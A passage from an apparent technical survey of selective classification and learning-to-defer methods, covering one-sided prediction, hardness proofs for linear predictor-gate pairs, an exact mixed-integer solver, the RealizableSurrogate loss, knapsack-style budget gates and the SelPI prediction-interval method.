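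The CIFAR-10 savings are smaller than they look, because bracketing missed its targets there. With so many pairs to choose from and only 1,000 validation images, the chosen pair probably often did well on those images by chance. At the 99.5% target, bracketing reached 99.1% agreement on test images, while the confidence threshold reached 99.6%. With a 99% target, the threshold also reached 99.1%, and it sent 39.9% of images, compared with 36.3% for bracketing. At equal agreement, the threshold sent 1.1 times as many images as bracketing, rather than 1.4 times. It also needed only one small network on the device, while bracketing needed two.

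On MNIST, the two methods' test results differ by at most 0.1 points at every target, so the savings there are real. The MNIST device was also simpler than the CIFAR-10 one, using only linear functions, and simple models can gain the most from one-sided training.

### One region for each class

Bracketing assumes two classes and a fallback that is always right. Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020), in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, drop both assumptions. Their model has one region of inputs, S_k, for each of K classes. It answers k inside S_k and abstains outside all the regions. A predictor and a gate amount to the same thing, with S_k as the set of inputs where g = 1 and f = k. The problem is to

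maximise Σ P(x ∈ S_k)

subject to Σ P(x ∈ S_k, y ≠ k) ≤ ε, with no overlap between regions

The sum in the constraint is the share of all inputs that the model answers wrongly. Selective risk is this share divided by coverage, so it can be much higher than ε.

Each term in the two sums involves only one region. If every class gets a fixed part ε_k of the error allowance ε, only the ban on overlaps connects the regions. Gangrade and colleagues drop the ban, which leaves K separate problems, one per class. Each problem is to find the largest region T_k in which inputs from other classes (false positives) make up at most ε_k of all inputs. An outer search tries different ways to divide ε among the classes.

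One of their examples has an exact solution. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let the label be class 1 with probability x and class 2 otherwise, and let each region be everything above or below a cutoff. If the region for class 1 runs from 1 − s to 1, its false positives are

∫ (1 − x) dx from 1 − s to 1 = s²/2

By symmetry, a region for class 2 from 0 to s has the same share. The total error is s², so the error limit gives s = √ε, and coverage is 2√ε. At ε = 0.01, each region is 0.1 wide and coverage is 0.2.

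An error limit of ε = 1% still allows a selective risk of 5% here, because the model answers 20 of every 100 inputs and gets one of those 20 wrong. Selective risk in this example is √ε/2, so reducing it to 1% would require ε = 0.0004, and coverage would fall to 4%.

Coverage also depends on how the allowance is divided. If class 1 received nine tenths of it, the regions would be 0.134 and 0.045 wide, and coverage would drop from 0.2 to about 0.18.

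### Repairing the overlaps

Regions found separately may overlap, but every input has only one label, so an input in two regions is a false positive in at least one of them. False positives make up at most ε of all inputs, so the overlaps also make up at most ε.

The same reasoning limits the coverage lost. Let C be the best coverage that regions without overlap can reach. Allowing overlap can't reduce the best total size, so for some division of the allowance the sizes of the separate regions add up to at least C. The repair then assigns each overlapping input to just one of its regions. For an input in m regions, this lowers the sum by m − 1. But that input was a false positive in at least m − 1 regions, and false positives total at most ε across all regions, so the repaired model's coverage is at least C − ε. The model also stays within the error limit, because removing an input from a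 region can't create a false positive.

Gangrade and colleagues state a weaker bound, C − 2ε. Their proof counts an input that lies in m overlapping regions m times, including once for the region that keeps it. The weaker bound also holds for a model that abstains on every overlap, since m ≤ 2(m − 1) when m ≥ 2.

For example, suppose that 96% of inputs are easy and that two groups, A and B, make up 2% each and have coin-flip labels. With ε = 0.02, the best model answers every input, and each group adds one percentage point of error. If each class gets an allowance of one point, its region has room for only one group. Both regions may include A, in which case the model answers only 98% of inputs after the repair and leaves half its allowance unused. Giving class 1 the whole allowance avoids this loss, because its region can then include both groups.

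The guarantee is useful only when ε is small. The published bound limits the loss of coverage to one percentage point at ε = 0.5%, but allows a loss of up to 20 points at ε = 10%.

The split also depends on limiting error, whereas a coverage budget sets a minimum share of inputs that the model must answer. If we minimised false positives subject to Σ P(x ∈ S_k) ≥ b, an input in more than one S_k would count more than once towards the budget. Repairing the overlaps would remove the extra counts and could leave coverage below b. To meet a coverage budget, Gangrade and colleagues adjust the output cutoff after training, as post-hoc thresholding does.

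### One network and one price

Solving the problems separately would take a network for each class and a search over every combination of allowances. With ten classes and 30 values for each, there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ combinations. Gangrade and colleagues therefore train a single network with a softmax output f_k for each class. Let A_k be the average of −log f_k over training images of class k, and let B_k be the average of −log(1 − f_k) over all other images. A_k is high when the region misses images of its own class, and B_k is high when it takes in images of others. The objective is

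Σ [A_k + λ_k · (B_k − φ_k) + μ · φ_k]

Training lowers the objective by changing the network and the allowances φ_k, and raises it by changing the weights λ_k, which can't be negative. While B_k exceeds φ_k, λ_k grows, and false positives for class k count more in the network's updates. Once λ_k exceeds μ, a larger allowance lowers the objective, so φ_k grows too.

This can settle only when λ_k = μ for every class. The allowances then cancel, and the objective becomes Σ (A_k + μ · B_k). A fixed weight μ could therefore also have produced any settled solution, and μ has the same role as ξ in bracketing.

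A_k leaves out false positives, which the original objective counted along with every other input in a region. Rewarding them would require a −log f_k term on images where f_k should be close to zero, and small changes in f_k there change the loss sharply. Leaving them out reduces coverage by at most another ε, for a total of at most 3ε.

The model answers with the top class when its output is at least t, and abstains otherwise. Gangrade and colleagues tried 30 values of μ and 100 values of t, and kept the combination with the highest coverage among those within the error limit on validation images. On CIFAR-10, the same μ was best at all 20 error limits they tested, so they needed only one network and changed only t.

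This abstention rule is softmax response, so the method differs from the usual baseline only in its training. Training starts from a network trained with cross-entropy, then updates the last layer on every pass through the data and the rest of the network on every twentieth pass.

The softmax is also a large part of why overlaps are rare. Gangrade and colleagues report that overlaps contain at most 0.09% of test images, far below the 2ε bound. Softmax outputs sum to one, so two of them can't both exceed one half, and the cutoffs chosen for the 0.5% limit were between 0.89 and 0.98.

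### Coverage on three image data sets

The table gives the percentage of test images that each method answered at three error limits, all with the same type of network:

| Data set | Error limit | One-sided prediction | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 80.6 | 75.1 | 73.0 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 74.0 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 64.1 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
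| SVHN | 2% | 95.8 | 95.7 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
| SVHN | 1% | 90.1 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 89.5 |
| SVHN | 0.5% | 82.4 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 2% | 90.5 | 88.2 | 84.3 | 87.4 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 1% | 85.4 | 80.2 | 78.0 | 81.7 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 0.5% | 78.7 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 74.5 |

One-sided prediction has the highest coverage in every row, and on CIFAR-10 its coverage is about five to seven points higher than that of softmax response. When coverage is fixed at 90% on CIFAR-10, its error is 4.67%, compared with 6.52% for softmax response and 6.14% for Deep Gamblers. At full coverage, ordinary training is slightly better, with an error of 9.58% compared with 9.74% for one-sided prediction.

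With the softmax-response baseline, though, rejecting the least confident 5% of CIFAR-10 images lowered the error by only 0.8 points, while rejecting the next 5% lowered it by 2.2. This is strange because the least confident images should contain the most mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues note the sharp bend in the curve at high coverage but don't explain it.

Later results suggest that all three baselines could have done better. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022) retrained them in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* and measured errors among answered images only, which is a stricter test. At 2% error on CIFAR-10, softmax response answered 85.8% of images, SelectiveNet 88.3% and Deep Gamblers 89.1%, all more than the 80.6% that one-sided prediction answered in the earlier experiments. SelectiveNet also beat softmax response in all nine comparisons, after losing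 eight of nine in the table above. Because results differ this much between training runs, a five-point lead is only weak evidence for the one-sided loss.

### Reliable agnostic learning

Training two one-sided classifiers and abstaining where they disagree is an older idea than bracketing. *Reliable Agnostic Learning* (Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, 2009) used it for spam filters and medical tests, where some mistakes are much worse than others. Agnostic learning makes no assumption about where the labels come from, and requires only a function almost as accurate as the best one in a given class. A positive-reliable learner must produce a function with almost no false positives, and almost as few false negatives as the best function in the class that has no false positives. A negative-reliable learner does the same with false positives and false negatives swapped.

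Kalai and colleagues build a classifier that makes almost no errors of either kind by training two classifiers separately, one that makes almost no false positives and one that makes almost no false negatives, and outputting "?" where they disagree. Their proof uses the same step as bracketing. Wherever the two classifiers disagree, one is wrong, so the share of "?" outputs is at most the sum of their error rates. Unlike bracketing, their method allows for noisy labels.

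They also show how to build a positive-reliable learner from an ordinary one. Each positive label stays positive with probability 1/2 + ε/4 (0.525 when ε = 0.1) and otherwise becomes negative, and the ordinary learner trains on the result. A group of inputs whose labels were all positive still has a positive majority, but if more than about 5% of the group's labels were originally negative, the majority is now negative. The learner therefore answers 1 only where positive labels are nearly certain. This method requires a more precise ordinary learner, whose error must be within ε²/2 (here 0.005) of the best possible. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) lists simpler ways to get a similar effect in practice, such as giving negative examples a large weight, which is what ξ does, or dropping some of the positive ones.

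### How hard one side is

Each one-sided problem still uses the 0-1 loss. Both methods by Gangrade and his colleagues replace it with a form of cross-entropy, so the proofs about optimal brackets and regions don't apply to the networks they trained.

The exact one-sided problem can be hard even for simple functions. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) study the problem of finding a flat boundary through the centre of normally distributed inputs with d features, with as few negative labels as possible on one side. They prove that no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d can always come within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the lowest possible error rate on that side, for any c > 0. The proof assumes that Learning With Errors, a problem about noisy equations that underlies some modern cryptography, is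 as hard as researchers believe.

The problem becomes easier if the solution only has to compete with functions that have no false positives, as in reliable learning. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis, 2024) gives an algorithm for normally distributed inputs and flat boundaries that runs in time polynomial in d for any fixed accuracy, with an exponent that grows at most with the logarithm of the required precision. The paper describes this as a strong separation from ordinary agnostic learning. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (Kanade and Thaler, 2014) found an earlier sign of the same gap without any assumption about the inputs. For majority votes over n yes/no features, its method for avoiding both kinds of error takes roughly 2^√n time, while every known agnostic method takes time exponential in n.

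Bracketing is on the easier side of this divide because its theory compares h⁻ only with functions that never leak. One-sided prediction compares its regions with the best regions whose false positives total at most ε. This is closer to the problem Huang and Juba prove hard.

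## Linear predictors and linear gates: a hardness proof and an exact solver

Training a linear predictor and a linear gate together is NP-hard, even when some pair makes no errors. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for every problem in NP.

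Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has published a proof. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) lists the question as unsolved, and *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports only rumours of unpublished AI results. An NP-hardness proof concerns the worst possible data, so a method can still work well on ordinary data.

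Mozannar, Lang and colleagues study linear functions in *Who Should Predict?* partly because simple models need less training data. Their data are expensive because the system hands inputs to a person, so each training example needs that person's answer as well as the true label. Many systems also train only a final linear layer on top of an existing network.

### Noisy labels

A linear function with a cutoff divides the inputs along a flat boundary, and the side where it outputs 1 is called a halfspace. With coverage fixed at 100%, the gate must accept every input, so the joint problem becomes ordinary classification under the 0-1 loss. If some halfspace fits every training label, linear programming can find one in polynomial time, because each example gives one linear inequality that the weights must satisfy.

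Even a little noise makes it hard to find an accurate halfspace. In *On Hardness of Learning Intersection of Two Halfspaces*, Khot and Saket (2008) cite a theorem that they attribute to two earlier groups. It shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a halfspace that is right on 51% of the examples, even when some halfspace is right on 99%. The result still holds if 99% is replaced by any percentage below 100 and 51% by any percentage above 50. A halfspace that gives every input the more common label is already right on at least 50%, and under the same assumption no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more.

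Mozannar and colleagues extend this to a predictor with a gate by adding a fallback that is always wrong. Deferring an input to this fallback never lowers the error, so the predictor in any low-error pair must itself be a halfspace with low error. Deferring to this fallback is equivalent to abstaining at a cost of c = 1, so the same argument covers the cost form at that value of c.

### A perfect pair that no fast method finds

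The main theorem in *Who Should Predict?* covers the noiseless case, where some linear predictor and linear gate, together with the fallback, make no errors. Even then, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair with an error below 1/2 − ε, for any fixed ε > 0. RP is the class of yes/no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with no false "yes" answers and a limited chance of missing a "yes". Researchers consider NP = RP about as unlikely as P = NP.

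The proof starts from the problem of learning an intersection of two halfspaces, where an input has label 1 if it lies in both halfspaces and label 0 otherwise. The predictor f is the first halfspace, the gate g is the second, and the fallback always says 0:

| In the first halfspace (f = 1) | In the second halfspace (g = 1) | Who answers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Predictor | 1 |
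| No | Yes | Predictor | 0 |
| Yes | No | Fallback | 0 |
| No | No | Fallback | 0 |

The system outputs 1 exactly when an input lies in both halfspaces, so its output is the product g·f. Any predictor and gate therefore make the same errors as the intersection of their two halfspaces. A fast algorithm for finding a good pair would also find a good intersection, and Khot and Saket proved that finding one is hard.

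The proof starts from an NP-hard puzzle about assigning labels to the nodes of a network. It turns each puzzle into close pairs of inputs, one positive and one negative, so a halfspace can classify both correctly only if its boundary passes between them. If the puzzle has a solution, the intersection of two halfspaces with parallel boundaries classifies every input correctly. If even the best assignment satisfies only a small share of the puzzle's constraints, then with probability at least 9/10 no combination of a few halfspaces gets noticeably more than half the inputs right. An algorithm that always did noticeably better than half when a perfect intersection exists could therefore distinguish the two kinds of puzzle. The theorem assumes NP ≠ RP because the construction places some of the inputs at random.

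*Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) describes the difficulty as a credit assignment problem. An input with label 1 must lie in both halfspaces, so the predictor and the gate both have a clear target. An input with label 0 only has to lie outside one of them, and the label doesn't show which. If it did, linear programming could find the predictor and the gate separately. With 100 inputs labelled 0, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide them between the two.

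### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem is about deferral to a fallback and doesn't automatically extend to abstention with a fixed penalty. In the proof, deferring an input with label 0 adds no loss. If every abstention instead adds a penalty c > 0, a pair with zero loss has to answer every input correctly, so its predictor alone fits all the data, and linear programming can find such a predictor. This is why Max Hinge can be convex and still find a perfect solution whenever one exists. The theorem also leaves open how hard it is to find an error-free pair under a coverage budget when there is no fallback.

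The hardness proof also applies only to algorithms that must output linear functions. In Khot and Saket's hard examples, the inputs with label 1 lie in a strip between two parallel boundaries, and a quadratic function can describe that strip. If the features include squares and products of the original ones, a linear classifier can classify every input correctly without a gate, and linear programming finds it.

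Nobody knows whether some richer kind of function always makes the problem easy. Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, notes that this is open even for two halfspaces. Alman and colleagues gave the first algorithm whose running time is less than exponential in the number of features n. For two halfspaces, the exponent in its running time grows roughly as √n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

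A margin (a gap between the inputs and the boundaries) makes the problem easier if the algorithm may output any function. According to *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces* (2025), the best known methods then take time d^O(log 1/γ) for d features and a margin of γ, which is slightly more than polynomial. If the output must be a pair of halfspaces, the problem can stay hard even with a margin, because Khot and Saket's construction still works when the margin shrinks only polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

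### An exact solver

An NP-hard problem can still be solvable at moderate sizes. Mozannar and colleagues write the linear problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints but requires some variables to be whole numbers. For training input i, let tᵢ be 1 if the predictor is wrong, and let rᵢ = 1 − gᵢ be 1 if the gate abstains. The system makes a predictor error when tᵢ = 1 and rᵢ = 0, which gives the product tᵢ·(1 − rᵢ). Because both variables are 0 or 1,

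tᵢ·(1 − rᵢ) = max(0, tᵢ − rᵢ)

Both sides are 1 when the predictor is wrong and the gate answers, and 0 in the other three cases. The program can express the maximum with a new variable φᵢ that must be at least 0 and at least tᵢ − rᵢ, because minimisation lowers φᵢ to the larger of the two. This step is exact, unlike the convex bounds described earlier.

Let w be the predictor's weights, v the gate's weights and yᵢ the label, which is +1 or −1. Let eᵢ be 1 if the fallback is wrong on input i, which the training data show. The program is to

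minimise Σ (φᵢ + eᵢ·rᵢ)

subject to, for every i,

φᵢ ≥ tᵢ − rᵢ and φᵢ ≥ 0

K·tᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢ·(w·xᵢ)

K·(rᵢ − 1) + γ·rᵢ ≤ v·xᵢ ≤ K·rᵢ + γ·(rᵢ − 1)

with every tᵢ and rᵢ equal to 0 or 1. K is a large enough constant, and γ is a small margin that keeps every score away from zero.

The second line of constraints makes tᵢ record the predictor's errors. For example, when K = 1 and γ = 0.01, a correct answer with yᵢ·(w·xᵢ) = 0.3 makes the right-hand side −0.29, so tᵢ can be 0. A wrong answer with yᵢ·(w·xᵢ) = −0.3 makes it 0.31, so tᵢ must be 1. The third line ties rᵢ to the gate's score v·xᵢ, which must lie between 0.01 and 1 when rᵢ = 1 and between −1 and −0.01 when rᵢ = 0. The margin can't be zero, because a gate with all its weights at zero would then satisfy the constraints for any choice of rᵢ, and the program could choose abstentions separately for each input.

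A coverage budget adds a single linear constraint:

Σ rᵢ ≤ (1 − b)·n

where n is the number of training inputs. SelectiveNet's penalty lets training fall short of the budget, but this constraint holds exactly on the training data. Mozannar and colleagues also show how to require equal error rates for two groups of people. For abstention at a fixed cost, one can replace eᵢ with c.

Solvers for such programs usually use branch and bound. They let tᵢ and rᵢ take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program whose optimal value is a lower bound on the error. They then fix one variable at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, and repeat. They can discard a branch once its lower bound is at least the error of a solution they already have.

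With all weights at zero, every tᵢ and rᵢ can be as small as γ/K, which is about 0.00001 in the published code, so the initial lower bound is practically zero errors whatever the data. This doesn't matter if a perfect pair exists, because the solver can stop as soon as it finds one. Otherwise, it may have to explore many branches to prove that no pair is better than the best it has found.

With 1,000 training inputs and 30 features, the program has 2,000 yes/no variables, 1,060 continuous ones and about 4,000 constraints. Mozannar and colleagues timed a commercial solver, Gurobi, on problems of about this size that had a perfect solution, and it always reached zero training error. The running time rose with the number of training inputs, which they call the biggest bottleneck. It also rose with the number of features until that roughly matched the number of inputs, then fell because perfect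 solutions became easier to find. They conclude that the method suits only moderately sized problems.

An exact fit to the training data can do worse on new data. The paper gives a bound on how much worse, but the bound is too loose to be useful. With 1,000 inputs, 30 features, weights of at most 1, 95% confidence and a fallback that is wrong 20% of the time, the bound on the increase in error rate is about 12, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

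### The RealizableSurrogate loss

For larger data sets and neural networks, Mozannar and colleagues propose a loss called RealizableSurrogate. The model has one softmax output for each class and one for abstaining. The loss on an input with label y is

−2·log₂(p_y + p_abstain) if the fallback is right

−2·log₂(p_y) if the fallback is wrong

This resembles the gambler's loss, except that the reserve keeps its full value when the fallback is right and drops to zero when the fallback is wrong.

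When the fallback is right, the model can answer correctly or abstain, and the loss is zero either way. The earlier cross-entropy loss, which treats abstaining as an extra class, penalizes committing to either option. On the same input it equals −log p_y − log p_abstain, which is about 1.4 when both outputs are 0.5 and about 4.6 when the model puts 99% on abstaining and 1% on the right class. It therefore pushes the predictor to learn inputs that the fallback already handles.

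Mozannar and colleagues construct an example in which this pressure leads to the wrong solution:

| Region | Share of inputs | Label | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5% | 0 | Right |
| B | 25% | 1 | Wrong |
| C | 12.5% | 0 | Wrong |
| D | 25% | 2 | Wrong |

Each of the model's four outputs can have a high score in only one region. A perfect model abstains in A and uses its three class outputs in B, C and D. But the cross-entropy loss favours using the output for class 0 in A, which is three times as large as C, even though the fallback is already right there. The model then has to guess in C. The table gives the lowest loss that each solution can reach when its scores can have any size:

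| Solution | True error | Cross-entropy loss | RealizableSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for class 0 used in C | 0% | 1.22 | 0 |
| Output for class 0 used in A | 8.3% | 0.69 | 0.5 |

The proof that RealizableSurrogate finds perfect solutions starts by showing that its loss is never below the true error. If the fallback answers wrongly, p_y is at most one half, so the loss is at least 2. If the predictor answers wrongly although the fallback was right, neither y nor abstaining has the highest output, so their outputs add up to less than two thirds and the loss is above 1.17. When a perfect pair exists, scaling up its scores without limit brings the loss to zero. The minimum is therefore zero, and any model that reaches it makes no errors.

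This loss is not convex. If it were, one could minimise it quickly for linear scores and so solve the problem that Khot and Saket proved hard. In the tests where a perfect linear solution existed, gradient descent reached zero training error, so those data sets were much easier than the worst case.

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether the loss also gives the best decisions when all functions are available and the labels are noisy. Mao and colleagues proved in 2024 that it does. They also found that two-stage training, which finds perfect solutions when each deferral has a constant penalty, can miss them when the penalty is the fallback's own error. The first stage trains the predictor in the ordinary way, without information about which inputs the fallback will handle, so a limited predictor may specialise in the wrong ones.

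In practice, training a predictor only on the inputs it answers also wastes data. Mozannar and colleagues therefore mix the loss with ordinary cross-entropy on all inputs, which plays a role similar to SelectiveNet's auxiliary head. The mixture no longer guarantees a perfect solution, and they tune the mixing weight and the gate's cutoff on validation data.

### Synthetic and real data

The main synthetic test used inputs with 30 features and two random halfspaces, one for the predictor and one for the gate. Where the gate let the predictor answer, the labels followed the predictor's halfspace and the fallback was wrong 30% of the time. Elsewhere the labels were random, but the fallback was always correct, so a linear predictor and gate could together achieve zero error. Mozannar and colleagues report that the exact solver and RealizableSurrogate came close to zero error and that all the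 other methods failed.

Their own table of results contradicts the last part. It gives the accuracy of the whole system, including the fallback's answers, in per cent:

| Data | RealizableSurrogate | Mixture of experts | Cross-entropy, extra class | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, perfect pair exists | 97.9 | 99.2 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
| Synthetic, no perfect pair | 87.9 | 77.4 | 82.8 | 79.7 |
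| CIFAR-10, simulated fallback | 79.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 | 74.7 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 67.0 | 66.3 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10, human answers | 96.9 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| Hate speech | 92.4 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 80.2 | 76.1 | 79.1 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 75.5 | 60.4 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
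| X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.6 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3 | 89.4 | 90.8 | 89.9 |

The mixture of experts weights the predictor's loss and the fallback's loss by the gate's probabilities, so it keeps the product of gate and loss. It had the highest accuracy when a perfect pair existed. This fits the theory, because its loss also has its minimum at perfect solutions. On the next two rows it did far worse than RealizableSurrogate.

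The exact solver isn't in the table, but it clearly outperformed the other methods in a test with 1,000 noisy examples. Its error was 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for RealizableSurrogate and 21.4% for the best earlier method. The best possible error was 7.5%. On this small problem, exact optimisation therefore reduced error more than the improved loss did.

RealizableSurrogate beat the cross-entropy loss on eight of the nine tasks with real human answers. But the confidence threshold, which uses an ordinary predictor, beat RealizableSurrogate on five of the nine, and the two were about equal on average. Most differences were under one percentage point. The ImageNet-16H test sets had about 240 images each, so a difference of one point there amounts to two or three images.

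The gain was larger with the simulated CIFAR-10 fallback, which recognised five of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the others. With a small network as the predictor, RealizableSurrogate beat the threshold by 4.8 points. Part of this gain probably comes from the gate rather than the predictor, because a threshold on the predictor's confidence doesn't account for which classes the fallback recognises.

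### The budget as a knapsack

When the class probabilities are known and any function is allowed, the best predictor is the same for every gate, so only the gate remains to be found. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, prove that finding the best yes-or-no gate under a budget is still NP-hard if some inputs are more common than others.

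Suppose that there are three possible inputs, the fallback is always right, and the gate may abstain on at most 60% of cases. Input A makes up 40% of cases, and the predictor is wrong on half of them. Inputs B and C make up 30% each, with an error rate of 45%. A greedy gate abstains on A first because it has the highest error rate, and then has no room for B or C:

| Gate | Abstains on | Share abstained on | Errors removed, as a share of all cases |
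|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Best yes-or-no gate | B and C | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Randomised | A, and B two thirds of the time | 0.6 | 0.29 |

This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each input is an item whose weight is its share of cases and whose value is the errors that abstaining on it removes. Charusaie and Samadi show that every knapsack problem corresponds to a gate problem of this kind. The randomised gate avoids the difficulty because it can take part of an item, just as the ideal gate under a budget answers a random fraction of the inputs at its cutoff.

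Under selective risk, which leaves out the fallback's answers, the greedy gate would have an error rate of 45% on the answered cases, better than the 50% for the best yes-or-no gate in the table.

This hardness is much milder than that of finding two halfspaces, because fast algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the best knapsack but can't guarantee a pair of halfspaces much better than guessing. It also nearly disappears when no input is common. Charusaie and Samadi prove that if n training examples have equal weight, sorting them and cutting at the budget gives the best yes-or-no choice, with a loss within 1/n of the best randomised choice. With 1,000 examples, the difference is at most 0.1 percentage points.

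Even when every input is rare, ties can make a fixed penalty per abstention miss the best solution, as happened with the ten envelopes. In another of Charusaie and Samadi's examples, the predictor is wrong half the time on every input and the fallback is always right, so the best gate abstains on everything when the penalty is below 0.5 and on nothing when it is above 0.5. If the budget allows abstaining on 60% of cases, only the gate that never abstains fits, and its error rate is 50%. Abstaining on any 60% of the inputs would lower the error rate to 20%.

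## Two gates under linked budgets: selective prediction intervals

SelPI, a regression method by Rubi and Katz, trains one neural network to output a point estimate, an interval indicating how far off that estimate may be, and a decision to abstain. Like SelectiveNet, which it extends, it runs gradient descent on the product of gate and loss. The main change is that SelPI has two gates, one to reject unreliable intervals and one to reject unreliable point estimates, and answers only when both accept.

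### Intervals and the point inside them

A prediction interval runs from a lower bound L to an upper bound U and should contain the true value with a chosen probability. *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* (Pearce, Zaki and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of scheduling a machine's repair, which is hard with only an estimate that the machine will fail in 60 days, but easy with an interval of 45 to 65 days at 99% probability.

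Good intervals are narrow and have a high capture rate, the share of true values that fall inside. Pearce and colleagues train for both with a loss that adds the average width to a penalty for a capture rate below the target. The average leaves out intervals that miss the true value, since those shouldn't shrink further. A small change to an interval rarely alters whether it captures the true value, so the penalty uses a smooth approximation of the capture rate.

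Simhayev, Katz and Rokach (2020), in *PIVEN*, add an output v between 0 and 1 that places a point estimate inside the interval:

ŷ = v·U + (1 − v)·L

With L = 10, U = 20 and v = 0.3, the estimate is 13. If the true value y also lies in the interval, the error can't exceed the width. More exactly, let v* = (y − L)/(U − L) be the position of the true value. Then

|ŷ − y| = |v − v*| · (U − L)

If the true value is 18, v* is 0.8 and the error is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the true value is 40, which lies outside the interval, v* is 3 and the error is 27. The interval's width therefore bounds the error only when the interval contains the true value.

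### Why width is a poor gate

Rejecting the inputs with the widest intervals is an obvious way to add abstention, but it can lower the capture rate. Suppose half the inputs have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have noise with a standard deviation of 3. The intervals extend 1.75 to each side for the quiet inputs and 7 for the noisy ones. They miss 8% of the quiet inputs and 2% of the noisy ones, for an overall capture rate of 95%. A gate that rejects the wide intervals keeps only the quiet inputs, so the capture rate falls to 92%. The training loss doesn't prevent this, because its penalty depends only on the overall capture rate.

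Rubi and Katz found the same pattern in real data when they measured how well width and the two gates predict each kind of failure. The table gives the median chance, over 18 data sets, that a signal ranks a random failure as more worthy of rejection than a random non-failure. Guessing would score 0.5. A large error is one above the median for captured values.

| Signal | Interval misses | Large error inside the interval |
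|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Interval gate | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Value gate | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Width does well on errors inside the interval because it is a factor in them. On misses it does worse than guessing.

The interval gate's 0.79 partly reflects faults in the intervals. *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2021) proves that if the capture rate is the same at every input, then width and capture are independent. Every input would then have the same chance of a miss, so any gate, including one based on width, would score 0.5 on misses. A gate can predict misses only if the model's intervals are predictably too narrow at some inputs.

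The gate would therefore help less if the intervals were better. Feldman and colleagues penalise any dependence between an interval's width and whether it captures the true value during training. In a synthetic test with a 90% target, this raised the capture rate from 80% to 86% in a large group of inputs and from 68% to 83% in a small, noisier group. Rubi and Katz did not compare their gates with intervals trained this way.

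### One loss for each gate

Let g₁ be the interval gate and g₂ the value gate, with budgets b₁ and b₂. For each training input i, let kᵢ be 1 if the interval captures the true value and 0 otherwise. The interval gate weights both the width and the capture rate:

W = Σ g₁ᵢ·kᵢ·(Uᵢ − Lᵢ) / Σ g₁ᵢ·kᵢ

C = Σ g₁ᵢ·kᵢ / Σ g₁ᵢ

The selective interval loss, for a capture target of 95%, is

W + λ·√(Σ g₁ᵢ) · max(0, 0.95 − C)² + μ · max(0, b₁ − average of g₁)²

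The square root gives the capture penalty more weight when C is estimated from more accepted inputs. As before, training uses a smooth version of kᵢ in C. The last term is SelectiveNet's coverage penalty.

The selective value loss is the average squared error under the other gate:

Σ g₂ᵢ·(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ g₂ᵢ

The loss as printed has no penalty for falling below b₂, so gradient descent would keep lowering the value gate on inputs with above-average errors. Rubi and Katz list a weight for such a penalty among the settings they tuned, so the loss they used in training presumably includes one.

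A single gate could weight both losses, but the losses can conflict. For example, a wide interval may contain the true value near one end while the point estimate is near the other. The interval loss then favours accepting the input, while the value loss favours rejecting it. Separate gates let the user choose how much abstention to allow for each kind of failure.

The full objective also includes auxiliary heads, which learn an interval and a point estimate from every input, as in SelectiveNet. All the penalties apply from the start. Rubi and Katz tried leaving out the capture penalty for the first fifth of training, but in some runs the lower bound rose above the upper bound and stayed there.

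### The Fréchet bound

An input gets an answer only if both gates accept it, so coverage is the average of g₁·g₂. The two budgets don't determine this average, but they do give it a minimum, known as the Fréchet bound. Neither gate exceeds 1, so for every input

(1 − g₁)(1 − g₂) ≥ 0

Multiplying this out and rearranging gives

g₁·g₂ ≥ g₁ + g₂ − 1

Averaging over all inputs then gives

coverage ≥ b₁ + b₂ − 1

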